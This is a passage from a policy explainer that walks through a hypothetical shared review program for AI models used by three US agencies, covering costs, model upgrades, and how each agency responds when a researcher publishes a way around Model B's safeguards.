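| What it reuses | The whole package | The whole package | Everything except the finding on safeguards |
| What it checks | Accuracy on 500 typical questions | Whether summaries leave out allergies or drugs | A version without the usual cybersecurity filters |
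| Condition it sets | No answers on survivor benefits, where errors are common | A doctor compares each summary with the record | Forty analysts, on an isolated network |

CISA can't reuse the finding on safeguards because it needs some of them switched off. It asks CAISI to test that version separately.

If the shared review costs $1 million and each agency spends $150,000 on its own checks, the total for three agencies is $1.45 million. Three complete reviews at $1 million each would cost $3 million. For twelve agencies, the totals would be $2.8 million with a shared review and $12 million with separate ones.

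In May, the developer prepares to release Model B and gives the program 30 business days' notice. Automated tests show a large jump in hacking ability, so CAISI reopens the findings on capabilities and safeguards. The accredited firm spends a week confirming that the extra protections promised in the framework are in place, but it doesn't repeat its review of governance. The agencies stay on Model A for four weeks after Model B's public launch.

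Model B passes the shared review, but the agencies still have to repeat their own checks. Social Security finds that Model B answers questions about survivor benefits correctly but invents office opening hours, which Model A never did. Veterans Affairs switches after two weeks. CISA waits until CAISI has tested the unfiltered version, since the jump in ability matters most there.

In August, a researcher publishes a reliable way around Model B's safeguards, and the program alerts all three agencies the same day. Social Security takes its chatbot offline because anyone on the internet could try the method. Veterans Affairs keeps using its system because only its own doctors have access and it logs their queries. Almost nothing changes for CISA, which had already removed the filters and relies on restricting who can use the model. The developer fixes the problem in nine days, CAISI retests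 the safeguards, and Social Security puts the chatbot back online.

For this arrangement to work, the contract must require the developer to keep the old model running until the new one's review is finished. Without this easily forgotten term, the developer could retire the old model on the day it launched the new one, and the agencies would have to choose between an unreviewed model and none at all.
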